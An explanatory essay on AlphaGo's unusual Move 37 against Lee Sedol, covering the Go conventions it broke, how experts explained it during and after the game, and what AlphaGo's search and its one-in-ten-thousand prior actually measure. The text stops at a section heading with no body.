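# AlphaGo's move 37 and how human experts explained it after the fact

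## The move, the match and the program

On 10 March 2016, in Seoul, the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional and one of the strongest players in the game's history. AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, placed a stone where professionals had learned not to. Its own model of human play gave a probability of about one in ten thousand that a human would choose the move. Commentators at first suspected a mistake but later admired the move, and over the following months and years professionals, DeepMind staff and programmers gave reasons for it. It is less clear how much those reasons explain, because a plausible reason found afterwards may not be what made the move good or what led the program to choose it.

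### Stones, territory and influence

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the empty intersections, or points, of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black goes first, and a stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the group and removes it from the board (*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, 2026). Stones that touch only diagonally do not yet form a group, so the opponent may be able to cut between them.

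The aim of Go is to control more of the board than the opponent, and capturing stones is a means to that end. The main way to control the board is to surround empty points, which players call territory. Territory takes fewer stones to surround near the edge, because the edge forms part of the boundary. A diagram in *How to Play Go*, from the Nihon Ki-in, the Japanese Go association, shows three areas of twelve points each, of which the one in the corner needs the fewest stones and the one in the open centre the most.

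Stones also have an effect on areas they do not surround. A row of black stones facing the empty centre encloses nothing, but it will help Black in any fight that breaks out nearby. This is influence. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, describe it as the effect of existing stones on the areas around them, and add that nobody can measure it exactly. (Lucas Baker worked at DeepMind; Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo in October 2015 and then trained against it.)

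Players count lines from the nearest edge, so the outermost line is the first. A stone on a low line is good for territory, and a stone on a higher line is good for influence. Baker and Fan quote a saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third brings territory, and the second brings only defeat.

### The game and the position

AlphaGo won the match 4–1 against Lee, who had eighteen international titles. The five games took place at the Four Seasons Hotel between 9 and 15 March. Game 2 began at 13:00 and, according to the American Go E-Journal, lasted nearly five hours. Aja Huang of DeepMind sat opposite Lee and placed the program's stones. *AlphaGo*, an index of the program's games on the site of the Dutch research institute CWI, lists AlphaGo as Black and Lee as White, with Lee resigning after 211 moves. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so Move 37 was AlphaGo's nineteenth stone.

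Go players name points by a letter, A to T from left to right without the letter I, and a number counted up from the bottom. The game record has Move 37 at P10, and so does the computer scientist Ken Regan in a blog post from the day after the game, *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016). Lee's previous stone, move 36, was at Q11. Column T is the right-hand edge, which makes Q the fourth line from that edge and P the fifth. The right side of the board then looked like this, with B for Black, W for White and an asterisk for Move 37:

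```
      M N O P Q R S T
 16   . . B . B . . .
 15   . . . . . B . .
 14   . . . . W W . .
 13   . . . . . . . .
 12   . . . . . . . .
 11   . . . . W . . .
 10   . . . * . . . .
  9   . . . . . . . .
  8   . . . . . . . .
  7   . . . . . . . .
  6   . . . . . W . .
  5   . . . . B W . .
  4   . B . B . W . .
  3   . . B W W . . .
```

White holds the lower right corner and has two stones further up the side. With the stone at Q11 between them, White lays claim to the whole right side. Black has loosely spaced stones along the bottom, including one at K4, just outside the diagram.

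Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, a blog post from the day of the game, points to three unusual moves AlphaGo made before move 37. At move 13, it left the bottom of the board for the top, although a professional would first have extended along the bottom. At move 15, it played Q5, threatening to cut between the white stones at R4 and R6, and Lee connected at R5. Players usually save that threat for much later, and would not make it before extending. AlphaGo added the extension, K4, only at move 29. Kierulf thinks the shoulder hit at move 37 made the whole arrangement of black stones work.

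Regan reports that the commentator Michael Redmond thought P7 was a more normal reply to Q11. A stone there would have supported the black stones at the lower right and prepared a push into White's side at R8. P10 supports them from further away and leaves White two obvious answers. White can play Q10, underneath the new stone, to firm up the right side, which is why P10 at first looked like a beginner's move to Regan. Or White can play P11 and push out towards the centre. Lee chose P11, AlphaGo extended to O10, Lee jumped to N12, and play moved to the lower left. Q10 stayed empty until AlphaGo played there on move 63.

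### Why players avoided the fifth line

A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side towards the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players use it to limit an area the opponent hopes to turn into territory. Go Magic's glossary entry *Katatsuki*, the Japanese name for the move, notes that the stone applies pressure without touching anything and is hard to cut off.

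A shoulder hit gives the opponent territory, as the ordinary case shows. White has a stone on the third line and Black plays a shoulder hit on the fourth. White pushes along the third line, beneath the black stone, and Black extends above. After a few such exchanges, White has a row of stones on the third line with territory under it, and Black has a row on the fourth line that gives it influence toward the centre. Each white stone in the row encloses two points between itself and the edge. If Black starts one line higher, against a white stone on the fourth line, each white stone encloses three.

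A rough calculation shows how much that extra line could matter. If the two rows ran all the way round the board, with White on the third line and Black on the fourth, White would surround 136 points and Black 121, a fairly even split. With White on the fourth line and Black on the fifth, White would surround 192 and Black 81. Counting the stones too, as the match's Chinese rules did, changes the comparison little. No real game looks like this, and the calculation leaves out the value of influence in a fight, but it suggests why players came to regard fourth-line territory as too much to give away.

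A fifth-line shoulder hit also trades a certain loss for an uncertain gain. White can already count the points along the edge, while Black's gain depends on fights that have not happened yet. Baker and Fan, discussing an exchange in another of AlphaGo's games, say this is why players usually avoid moves that make the opponent solid.

Accounts differ on how strict the convention was. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), an essay on meaning that uses the game as an example, describes the shoulder hit as a standard technique around the third and fourth lines that professionals considered bad play on the fifth. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, describes a stricter rule in a recollection reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). He says that players learn they can make this move only on the third or fourth line, and that Move 37 broke all the conventions of Go.

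That is probably too strong. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread from the time of the match, Robert Jasiek replied to the news of the shoulder hit by recalling how Takemiya, a top-ranked professional, had played when building a huge centre. Takemiya had made reducing moves on the sixth line that gave the opponent fourth-line territory, and had also played on the 5-5 point against a stone on the 4-4 point. The 5-5 move is itself a fifth-line shoulder hit, in a corner. Jasiek cites no particular games, so this is weak evidence of how often such moves were played. Still, it suggests that the convention had known exceptions, and that a player with an unusually strong preference for the centre could break it when the rest of the board seemed to justify doing so. Players thought the move was a bad exchange in most positions, and they had stopped looking for the exceptions.

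### AlphaGo

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a tree search. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million moves from 160,000 games on an internet server, so its output is roughly an estimate of how likely a strong human is to play each move. A move's probability before any search is called its prior. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The search tries out sequences of moves, using the policy network to choose which moves to explore and the value network to help evaluate the resulting positions. It gathers statistics on how well each candidate move turns out, and the program plays the move that those statistics favour. DeepMind also had versions of the program play many games against one another and used the results for further training. AlphaGo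 estimates the chance of winning, not the margin, so it ranks a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half above an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty points.

### Three questions about one move

The match report in the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) calls Move 37 apparently the turning point of the game, a move that AlphaGo thought good but that "would never be played by a human player". This description makes three separate claims. The first depends on the position on the board, the second on AlphaGo's networks and search, and the third on how humans learn Go.

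An account of merit explains why a move is good on the board. It would be just as true if a person had played the stone, and other players can test it by working through the variations. Examples are Kierulf's remark that the shoulder hit made the earlier stones work and Regan's observation that P10 had influence towards the centre and the top. Such accounts can conflict. Silver says the move made a pattern in the middle of the board that won the game. Regan, relying on a professional commentary, says it did not win the game, because Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards.

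An account of process describes how the program chose the move. It would draw on the prior, the numbers from the search and the training behind both, and it could be complete even if the move were terrible. Three days later, towards the end of game 4, which Lee won, AlphaGo played some strange moves that lost points, according to the British Go Association. An engineer with the right records could perhaps trace how the search arrived at each of them, even though they were bad moves.

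The move surprised experts because of something about the experts themselves, and Silver's point about what players learn is one such explanation. Timings that a GitHub user, junkwhinger (2016), compiled from the match give some idea of how one-sided the surprise was. AlphaGo took 81 seconds over Move 37, less than it had spent on four of its eighteen earlier moves in the game. Lee took 937 seconds over his reply, more than he spent on any other move that day. Surprise is poor evidence of quality, though. A commenter in *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, points out that even a random move can unsettle an opponent. The one-in-ten-thousand figure is also at least partly a measure of surprise, because it comes from a network that DeepMind trained to predict human moves. On its own, it doesn't show whether the move was good.

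The person who opened that discussion wanted to know what was special about the move and hoped to grasp the intuition behind it as AlphaGo might have "understood" it. They also suggested that a pretty good explanation would be that an extensive tree search from this position, guided by certain heuristics, favours Move 37. That might be a good account of the process, but it wouldn't tell a Go player what purpose the stone at P10 served. The main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, separately attributed the surprise to professionals at the time having no feeling that this sort of exchange could be good in this sort of position.

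Why move 37 was good and why AlphaGo chose it are separate questions. DeepMind designed the program to find winning moves, so in one sense it chose the move because the move was good. But that explanation applies equally to every good move AlphaGo made, and it leaves open which features of this position raised the program's estimate of its chances. A professional may say, correctly, that P10 limits White's right side while helping Black in the centre, but the networks may have been responding to something else, or to that and much more. Kierulf notes that Black ended up with ten points of territory in the area. That may well be part of the move's merit, but AlphaGo selected moves by their estimated chances of winning, not by the amount of territory they gained.

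This gap leaves room for rationalization, meaning a plausible reason supplied afterwards that need not match either the move's merit or the program's process. In *AI Finds A Way*, one DeepMind team member recalls spending the next hour or two "discussing and rationalizing" what AlphaGo's plan was or could be. A reason that starts out this way can still turn out to be right, but the evidence required depends on whether it concerns the move's merit, the program's process or the surprise the move caused. A claim about merit needs variations and, ideally, an evaluation by a stronger player or program. A claim about process needs the program's own numbers, and a claim about surprise needs to be true of the people who were watching. It is fair to judge each expert's account of Move 37 by the question it answers, and to give it no credit for the other two.

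## What experts said during the game and just after it

AlphaGo played Move 37 towards the end of the first hour of a game that lasted nearly five hours. For about four hours, people commented on the move without knowing who would win. After Lee resigned, everyone who discussed it knew that AlphaGo had won. Later retellings often mix remarks from the two periods. The order matters because anyone who changed their mind during the game must have been responding to the position on the board or to other people, while anyone who did so afterwards may have been influenced a good deal by the result.

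### Before anyone knew the result

Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, 9 dan, and Chris Garlock, then managing editor of the American Go E-Journal, presented the English broadcast. Redmond put the black stone on his demonstration board, then doubted he had the right point. Regan, who was watching, recalls in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* that Redmond suspected a transmission error. Redmond called the move very surprising, and Garlock said he had thought it was a mistake.

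Calling move 37 a "mistake" could mean that AlphaGo chose a bad point or that somebody relaying the moves put the stone on the wrong one. The earliest reactions were mostly about the relaying. In *AI Finds A Way*, Silver recalls that players wondered whether the operator had slipped, and *The story of AlphaGo*, a 2019 online exhibition from Google Arts & Culture, describes a commentator double-checking his screens. Before professionals had any view on whether the move was bad, they thought it so unlikely that they doubted AlphaGo had played it.

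Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a transcript of the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, includes some of the reactions that followed. One commentator said that the stone was a little high, that players don't normally make a shoulder hit on the fifth line, and that coming on top of a fourth-line stone was really unusual. There was also excitement about an original move, the kind that people play Go for. But a commentator also admitted not knowing whether it was "a good or bad move at this point".

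Some of the admiration came before the result, so the result can't explain all of it. But at this stage people admired the move's originality, and they openly said they couldn't judge its quality. The height of the stone explains why the move surprised them, but not why the usual objection to a high shoulder hit should hold or fail in this position. Redmond's preference for P7 went a little further, because he named another move and gave it a purpose, which lets a player compare the two.

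Earlier in the broadcast, a member of the AlphaGo team had visited the commentators and agreed that a slow-looking move might mean the program had calculated a high chance of winning, since it ignores the winning margin. Anyone who remembered this had some reason to interpret an odd move the same way before looking at the position.

Myungwan Kim, a Korean 9-dan professional, commented on a separate stream for the American Go Association. Viewers expected it to start an hour into the game, at about the time Move 37 appeared. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a user who tuned in at around move 150 reported that Kim could find no mistakes by Lee, except perhaps a failure to start a ko (a fight in which the players take turns capturing a stone on the same spot) at the top. This report is second-hand and concerns the whole game, but it suggests that more than a hundred moves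 after Move 37, a top professional had not found a clear mistake by Lee, including in his reply to that move.

The same user had also seen comments that Gu Li, one of Lee's long-standing Chinese rivals, and other Chinese professionals had supposedly laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves. They reportedly rated it as the work of a 4- or 5-dan professional, well below their own level. The user asked whether this was the shoulder hit, but nobody in the discussion confirmed it. If the comments were accurate and referred to Move 37, they would be the clearest negative judgment of it from players of Lee's class.

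### The London office

Marc Lanctot, a researcher who had worked on AlphaGo, was watching with colleagues at DeepMind's London office at about five in the morning while Lucas Baker narrated the game for them. In an account published only in August 2026, in *AI Finds A Way*, Lanctot describes Baker as a great narrator who knew both Go and the technology behind the program. When Move 37 appeared, Baker was taken aback and paused. He then spent some time trying aloud to work out why AlphaGo had chosen the move, and said he would not expect to see it in a human game.

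Lanctot writes that everyone in the room could tell something unexpected had happened, but many couldn't explain it. After an hour or two of "rationalizing," they were still unsure how the game would unfold.

These people had helped build the program, but they were looking for an explanation on the board, like everyone else. Knowing how AlphaGo worked in general did not tell them why it had chosen P10 over P7. They may also have been asking slightly the wrong question. AlphaGo's search produces statistics about moves and the sequences that might follow them, and it isn't obvious that anything in those statistics corresponds to a plan a human player could state.

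Lanctot chose the word "rationalizing" in 2026, when recalling an hour of conversation from ten years earlier. Lanctot also admits to not having grasped how unexpected the move was until the public reacted, with articles, expert discussions and even T-shirts. Some of the significance of that hour may therefore have entered the memory later. But the memory of not knowing is fairly credible, because people who look back on a success at their own workplace have more reason to remember understanding it than being puzzled.

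### Lee's absence and his reply

Lee was away from the board when Huang placed the stone. In the film, according to Coconote, Lee has gone out to smoke, and Fan Hui remarks that AlphaGo plays on whether or not its opponent is there. A commentator wants to see Lee's face when he sees the move, and then somebody announces that he is back. A review of the film in American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* also mentions the scene, with Lee smoking alone on a terrace.

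People described this differently at the time. Cade Metz, who covered the match for Wired, wrote that Lee stood up and left the room after the move, and quoted a commentator who thought he had gone to wash his face and recover. Regan also imagined Lee leaving his chair in reaction to the move. RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo beat a Go world champion*, republished from the Atlantic, describes him walking out after the move and coming back composed.

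The film may show events out of order, but Fan Hui's remark and the commentators' wait for Lee to return both fit the version in which Lee left before the move. If that version is right, the best-known sign of the move's effect on him was just a cigarette break. The commentators saw a shocking move and an empty chair and reasonably guessed that the two were connected, and their guess spread because it made a better story.

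Lee's long think is better documented, although the figures vary. In the film, Fan Hui says that Lee took more than 12 minutes over a reply that would normally take one or two. Metz reported nearly 15 minutes, and Regan over 15 of the 95 that Lee had left. The timings by junkwhinger show 937 seconds, or just over fifteen and a half minutes. Lee's clock was running while he was away from the board, so the longest figures probably include some time before he had seen the move, which might explain why Fan Hui's figure is lower.

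Lee spent about a sixth of his remaining time on one move. This is good evidence that he found the position difficult, but not that he thought it was bad for him. An unfamiliar mistake can take as long to answer as an unfamiliar good move, because the player has to work out how to punish it.

The lost time may have mattered later. In the Korea Times report *AlphaGo victorious once again*, Park and Lee (2016) attributed Lee Sedol's defeat to time pressure and estimated that AlphaGo had been ahead on the clock by 25 minutes on average. In Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), the Korean 9-dan commentator Yoo Changhyuk thought Lee Sedol had played safe and then made the losing mistakes in byo-yomi, the one-minute periods that begin when a player's main time runs out.

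If they are right, Move 37 may have helped AlphaGo win partly by taking up a quarter of an hour of Lee's time. That effect would depend on surprise and would disappear once players had seen the move a few times. It would also be hard to separate from everything else Lee spent time on, since he played slowly throughout.

Lee's comments at the press conference were about the game as a whole and covered Move 37 only by implication. He said he was speechless and called the game "a very clear loss" in which he never felt he was leading, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). Metz adds that Lee thought AlphaGo had made no real mistakes and had played a nearly perfect game.

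Lee's better-known comment on the move comes from the film. He says he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but this move changed his mind, and he came to see the program as creative and the move as beautiful. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) said more generally that Go has so many possible positions that AlphaGo has to be creative as well as calculate.

Lee's opinion of the move deserves weight because he had to answer it and had more reason than anyone to look for its faults. But he called the move and the program "creative" without saying what the stone at P10 achieved. He also said this after the loss, so his remark can't show what he thought during those fifteen minutes. The nearest thing to evidence of that is his choice of P11 over Q10. Regan thinks Lee felt he had to defend the area above, which suggests that Lee took the influence of Black's stone seriously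 at once, whatever he thought of the move overall.

### After Lee resigned

Redmond praised the game that evening. British Go Association coverage quotes him as saying that AlphaGo had played some "innovative and dangerous looking moves, but managed to make them work". He also told Google that the opening was beautiful, though openings had been the less impressive part of the program's earlier games. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, was pleased that AlphaGo had played moves that were, "according to the commentators", surprising and beautiful.

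As his qualification indicates, DeepMind's founder, Hassabis, relied on the commentators for the view that the moves were beautiful, and so did many of the reporters. One reporter says in the film that he followed the game through the commentators and was confused whenever they were. Google's summary after the match also cited commentators for the "beautiful" moves. Four or five reports of the move's beauty may therefore go back to one or two people who could judge it. Fan Hui called Move 37 itself beautiful, whereas Redmond was talking about the opening and the game.

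The next day, 11 March, Redmond went over both games with Garlock for the American Go E-Journal. He said Lee's move 27 in game 1 was an overplay that got Lee into trouble. He had expected AlphaGo's move 102 in the same game, because White had to do something of that sort. On the opening of game 2, he explained that Black has to play fast or aggressively because of komi, the points White receives for going second, and that AlphaGo had done so.

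Redmond, the professional who had commented on the game live, was explaining other moves in ordinary Go terms, but he gave no such explanation for Move 37. He said the move had really surprised him. He had heard from DeepMind that the program rated it very unlikely at first and then rated it higher after searching, but he added that he still didn't really understand the mechanics.

Redmond did not credit the move with the win either. He thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game, after which Lee played a few slack moves and AlphaGo subtly built up an advantage. This is hard to reconcile with Lee's feeling that he had never led. Hassabis said that AlphaGo had been confident from about halfway through, while the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead. The experts disagreed about when the game turned, so it is difficult to attribute the win to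 any particular move.

### Two readings of how the stones fit together

Anders Kierulf published a blog post on 10 March, after the game had ended. He had watched Redmond's commentary live and Kim's afterwards, and had read a third commentary on the website Go Game Guru. He thought the "creative shoulder hit" at move 37 justified both the early threat at move 15 and the late extension at move 29.

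Lee answered the early threat by connecting at R5, which left White solid in the corner and took away Black's chance to cut there later. In return, Black had a stone at Q5, on the outside. Kierulf seems to suggest that the black stones along the bottom justified this loss once P10 supported them from further up the board.

This account explains why the move was good and names particular stones, so others could show it to be wrong. A strong player could check whether P10 would be worth less without the exchange at Q5 and R5, or compare it with a Black stone at P7 instead. Kierulf did neither in a short and mostly humorous post, and Move 37 may have been good even if move 15 was a small loss.

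Fan Hui, who was in Seoul as an adviser to DeepMind, made a similar but broader claim when he spoke to Metz after the game. The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google’s AI play Go* (2016) reprints the opening of Metz's article, where Fan Hui at first finds the move odd, then says he has never seen a human play it and repeats the word "beautiful". Later in the article, Metz reports that Fan Hui needed about ten seconds to see how the move connected with the 18 black stones already on the board.

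Snell's *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* quotes Metz as writing that AlphaGo was in essence abandoning a group of stones on the lower half of the board, and that the commentators could not begin to evaluate the move. Fan Hui's view that the move brought the stones together therefore contradicted the natural first impression.

In the film, Fan Hui describes a slower change of mind. The move was a big shock, and he first thought that humans would never play it because it is bad, though "we don't know why". As he kept looking, he began to wonder whether the move, though perhaps bad for a human, might be right for AlphaGo. He says only later in the sequence that it made all the earlier stones work together like a network.

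The two versions are compatible if the first glimpse took ten seconds and the conviction took longer. But Fan Hui gave both from memory, when he already knew who had won, and no remark from the first minute after the move survives to confirm the ten seconds. He had played against AlphaGo more than any other professional and had watched it improve, so he may have recognised a style that the commentators were seeing for the first time. That experience had also taught him to give the program the benefit of the doubt. His remark "For AlphaGo, why not?" sounds more like trust in a strong opponent than a discovery about the right side of the board.

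Fan Hui's claim also lacks detail. He did not tell Metz which of the 18 stones gained from P10, or what Black could now do that had been impossible before, though he had room for this in the written commentary he published later. Professionals perceive such relations quickly and may be right long before they can give reasons, so ten seconds is long enough for a sound judgement, but too short for anyone else to check it.

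Both readings have a further difficulty. A program that picks whatever move best suits the stones already on the board will tend to leave stones that fit together. Someone looking back can see a design running from move 15 to move 37, even if the program took no account of P10 when it played move 15.

### Analysis or the result?

Metz drew the most direct inference from the result, writing that AlphaGo's eventual win proved the move's value. But Black made 106 moves in that game, and by that reasoning the win would prove the value of every one of them. AlphaGo also won three other games in the match without an equally famous fifth-line shoulder hit.

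AlphaGo's win is decent evidence that Move 37 was not a disaster, but very weak evidence that it was better than P7. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AlphaGo would beat Lee 80 per cent of the time after a good Move 37 and 70 per cent of the time after a slightly poor one, and that someone starts out thinking the two equally likely. Learning that AlphaGo won should raise their confidence that the move was good from 50 per cent to about 53. If the only alternative to a good move were a blunder that left AlphaGo with a 20 per cent chance, the win should raise it from 50 to 80.

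People on the forum nevertheless began to reconsider the move quickly. The user who passed on the rumour about Gu Li suggested that, if the shoulder hit was the move in question, it might show how important and misunderstood the centre still was. Another replied that Gu and the others might have to re-evaluate their criticism. Neither offered a variation, and the main new information they had since the laughter was that Lee had lost. Jasiek also replied in the thread after the game, but his argument didn't depend on the result because it cited Takemiya's high reducing moves as a precedent.

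The rest of the game gave some evidence about Move 37 apart from the score. The obvious objection to the move was that White could secure territory with Q10. Lee never played there, and Regan notes that by the closing phase Black had forced White's boundary back two lines towards the edge, from Q to S. So the feared loss of territory did not happen in this game. A sceptic could fairly reply that this only shows what followed P11, and that the test of the shoulder hit is what happens when White takes the territory. Nothing that Redmond, Kierulf or Fan Hui said in those first days answers this objection.

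After game 4, the Korean commentator Song Taegon told Google that players had begun to rethink moves they had previously regarded as bad. Asked about this in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Chris Maddison, a contributor to AlphaGo, called Move 37 a great example of a choice that didn't fit conventional wisdom. But in discussing game 4, Maddison said it is generally quite difficult in Go to decide which moves are decisive.

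Later accounts were less cautious. On the night of the game, Hassabis had mentioned only "moves" in the plural. By 2019, he was describing Move 37 in Google Arts & Culture as the critical move that helped AlphaGo win, and saying it had played a decisive role in the game. He argued there that anyone can be original on a Go board by playing at random, so a move counts as creative only if it is also effective. By that definition, calling Move 37 creative requires first showing that it was good. Hassabis's evidence for this was the move's decisive role, which Redmond had not claimed for it the day after the game.

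The article that RealKM republished goes further and calls the move's cleverness "immediately apparent". It was not apparent to the commentators, who said so on air, or to Baker, or at first to Fan Hui. Psychologists call this sort of error hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was easier to foresee than it was.

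## What AlphaGo's own records show

Redmond admitted the day after the game that he didn't really understand how AlphaGo's search worked. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes most of the mechanics, in enough detail for a reader to work through the arithmetic. DeepMind also released a few facts about what the search did at move 37.

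The paper covers the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. Lee faced a stronger version five months later, which combined the same parts in a similar way, though some settings may have changed. The published program resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10 per cent, whereas *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives AlphaGo's estimate when it resigned game 4 as below 20 per cent. The calculations below show how the published method treats an unlikely move, but don't reconstruct the numbers from Seoul.

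### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo's search starts from priors supplied by a policy network. That network learned from 28.4 million positions in games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, an internet Go server, so AlphaGo's first list of candidate moves came from human habits. DeepMind also trained a second policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and it beat the first in more than 80 per cent of their games. But the search worked better with the weaker, human-trained network. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while the self-trained network concentrates on a single best one.

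The program then runs a large number of simulations. Each one starts at the current position and goes down the tree a move at a time, always taking the move with the highest score. The score is the sum of two numbers. One is the move's estimated value, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so that 0 means an even chance and 0.05 means 52.5 per cent. The other is a bonus that encourages exploration:

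```
bonus = 5 × prior × √(simulations so far) / (1 + visits to this move)
```

The 5 is the paper's exploration constant, and "simulations so far" counts those that have passed through the position in question. A high prior gives a move a large bonus at first. Each visit to the move shrinks its bonus, while visits to other moves slowly raise it. Early in the search the priors mostly determine where the simulations go, and later the values do.

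When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position in two ways. The value network gives one estimate. For the other, a much cruder policy plays the game to the end for both sides, and the program records the winner. This playout policy also learned from human games. It picks a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, but it predicts the human move only 24 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent. AlphaGo gives the two evaluations equal weight. In DeepMind's tests, this version won at least 95 per cent of games against versions that used only one of them.

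AlphaGo uses the result to update the value and visit count of every move along the path. At first, it evaluates a newly tried move using only the value network's estimate of the resulting position and playouts from there. Once the move has about 40 visits, AlphaGo adds that position to the tree and begins to examine the opponent's replies one by one.

At the end of its search, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which need not be the one with the highest value. The visit count is more reliable because a move with only three visits may have a high value by luck, while a move gets a hundred thousand visits only if its value stays high. If the most visited move and the highest-valued move differ, AlphaGo searches for longer.

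### How an unlikely move gets searched

Suppose a move has a prior of 0.0001 and AlphaGo has not tried it yet, so its value is 0. Its main rival has a prior of 0.4, a value of 0.05 and 70 per cent of all visits. The untried move's score is just its bonus, which is 0.0005 times the square root of the number of simulations. The rival's score is 0.05 plus a bonus that shrinks as it gets more visits.

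| Simulations so far | Score of the rival | Score of the untried move |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
| 19,800 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

The untried move catches up after about 19,800 simulations, and the program then tries it for the first time. Silver and colleagues report roughly 1,000 playouts a second per processor thread from an empty board. The single-machine version had 48 processors and the distributed version had 1,202. The real rate would have been lower than these figures imply, because one machine had to direct all the simulations, but 20,000 simulations probably took at most a few of the 81 seconds AlphaGo spent on Move 37.

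After the first visit, the prior hardly helps the move. At 20,000 simulations, the bonus from the prior is about 0.071 before the first visit, 0.035 after it, and 0.006 after ten visits. From then on, the move gets more simulations only if its value is high enough.

A move that the policy network almost ruled out can become the program's clear choice even if it is only slightly better than its rival. Suppose its value settles at 0.06 and the rival's at 0.05, a difference of half a percentage point in the chance of winning, and no other move comes close. It would overtake the rival after about 200,000 simulations. After a million, the rival would have about 200,000 visits and the new move most of the rest.

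These figures are uncertain because AlphaGo adjusts the priors before the search uses them, and the paper's description of the adjustment is ambiguous. The paper gives a softmax temperature of 0.67. A temperature below 1 normally makes likely moves likelier and unlikely moves much less likely. That would cut a raw probability of 0.0001 to a few in a million, and the first visit would come only after more than ten million simulations. But the paper writes the temperature as an exponent on the probabilities, which, taken literally, would raise the prior to about 0.001 and bring the first visit within a thousand simulations. It is also unclear whether the figure DeepMind announced for Move 37 is from before or after this adjustment. The mechanism is the same in all three cases, but the wait could have been anything from negligible to a good part of AlphaGo's thinking time.

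### What "one in ten thousand" measures

A few days after the match, Google wrote that, according to its data, Move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". It didn't say which part of the program the figure came from. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) traces it to the policy network that learned to imitate human players. This fits Google's wording, but so would the playout policy, which also learned to predict human moves. The playout policy is far less accurate, though, so DeepMind would have had little reason to use it.

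The figure is a prediction of how often strong players on an internet server would choose P10 in this position. Most of these players were weaker than Lee. More than a third of the training games were handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones, so they began quite differently from professional games. The network might well have given a different number if it had been trained only on top professionals' games. A network trained without human games would be estimating something else, which matters when comparing the figure with KataGo's prior for the move.

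The figure is also separate from AlphaGo's evaluation of the move, which is in the values and visit counts after the search. These can completely contradict the prior. DeepMind tested the human-trained policy network alone, without search, and rated it at 1,517 points, compared with 2,890 for the full program on a single machine. On this scale, a gap of 230 points means that the stronger side wins 79 per cent of the time.

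Redmond described AlphaGo as first rating the move very unlikely and then rating it higher. This confuses the prior, which is AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a human was to play there, with its ranking of moves after searching. AlphaGo could finish its search with P10 as its first choice without the prior changing.

#### How far to trust so small a number

There is some reason to trust the network's one-in-ten-thousand estimate. Training penalised the network heavily whenever a human played a move it had given a tiny probability. If people had played its one-in-ten-thousand moves one time in a thousand, further training should have raised those probabilities. Its small probabilities should therefore be roughly right on average.

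The average covers many positions, though, and this one occurred once, so nobody can count how often people play P10 in it. The 57 per cent accuracy that Silver and colleagues report measures how often the network's first choice matched the human move, which is almost no evidence of how accurate its very low probabilities are. DeepMind set aside a million positions for testing, so it could have gathered all the moves with a probability near 0.0001 and counted how many of them people actually played. Even if people had played exactly 1 in 10,000 of them, the true figure could still be 1 in 1,000 for one such move and 1 in 100,000 for another.

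Rotating or reflecting the board also changes the network's output slightly, although the position is equivalent under the rules of Go. Averaging over all eight orientations improved the largest tested version's accuracy by about a percentage point. During a search, AlphaGo used one orientation at random. A very small probability could change by a fairly large factor between orientations, so "one in ten thousand" is best read as an order of magnitude, and the difference between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 30,000 matters little.

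Human players commonly make moves that the network considers extremely unlikely, even though any particular one of these moves is extremely rare. If a position has 200 legal moves with a probability of 0.0001 each, the chance that a player chooses one of them is 2 per cent. A player who makes a hundred moves in such positions during a game would be expected to make about two of this kind. Most would presumably be slips or experiments.

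#### Lee's move 78

Google gave the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for move 78 of game 4, which Lee played three days after move 37 and which turned that game around. So a human can play a move with such a low probability. The use of the same round number for two very different moves also suggests that DeepMind was rounding.

Move 37 and Lee Sedol's move 78 started with the same tiny prior probability, but AlphaGo found the first and failed to deal with the second. *Reward Reports* attributes the failure to AlphaGo's search, which pruned sequences that looked irrelevant, and to move 78 being so far from earlier games that AlphaGo couldn't calculate its significance. It adds that experts considered AlphaGo's moves from 79 to 87 poor.

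A low prior might explain why AlphaGo didn't foresee move 78, but it can't explain the poor moves that followed, because by then the stone was on the board. AlphaGo must also have misjudged the positions after it or missed the replies that mattered. Wikipedia's article on AlphaGo reports an explanation from Aja Huang that involves both networks, but it describes the value network as judging how likely Lee's move was, which is the policy network's job. Moves 37 and 78 differed in how well AlphaGo evaluated what came next, which the prior can't explain because it was the same for both.

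### What Fan Hui found in the data

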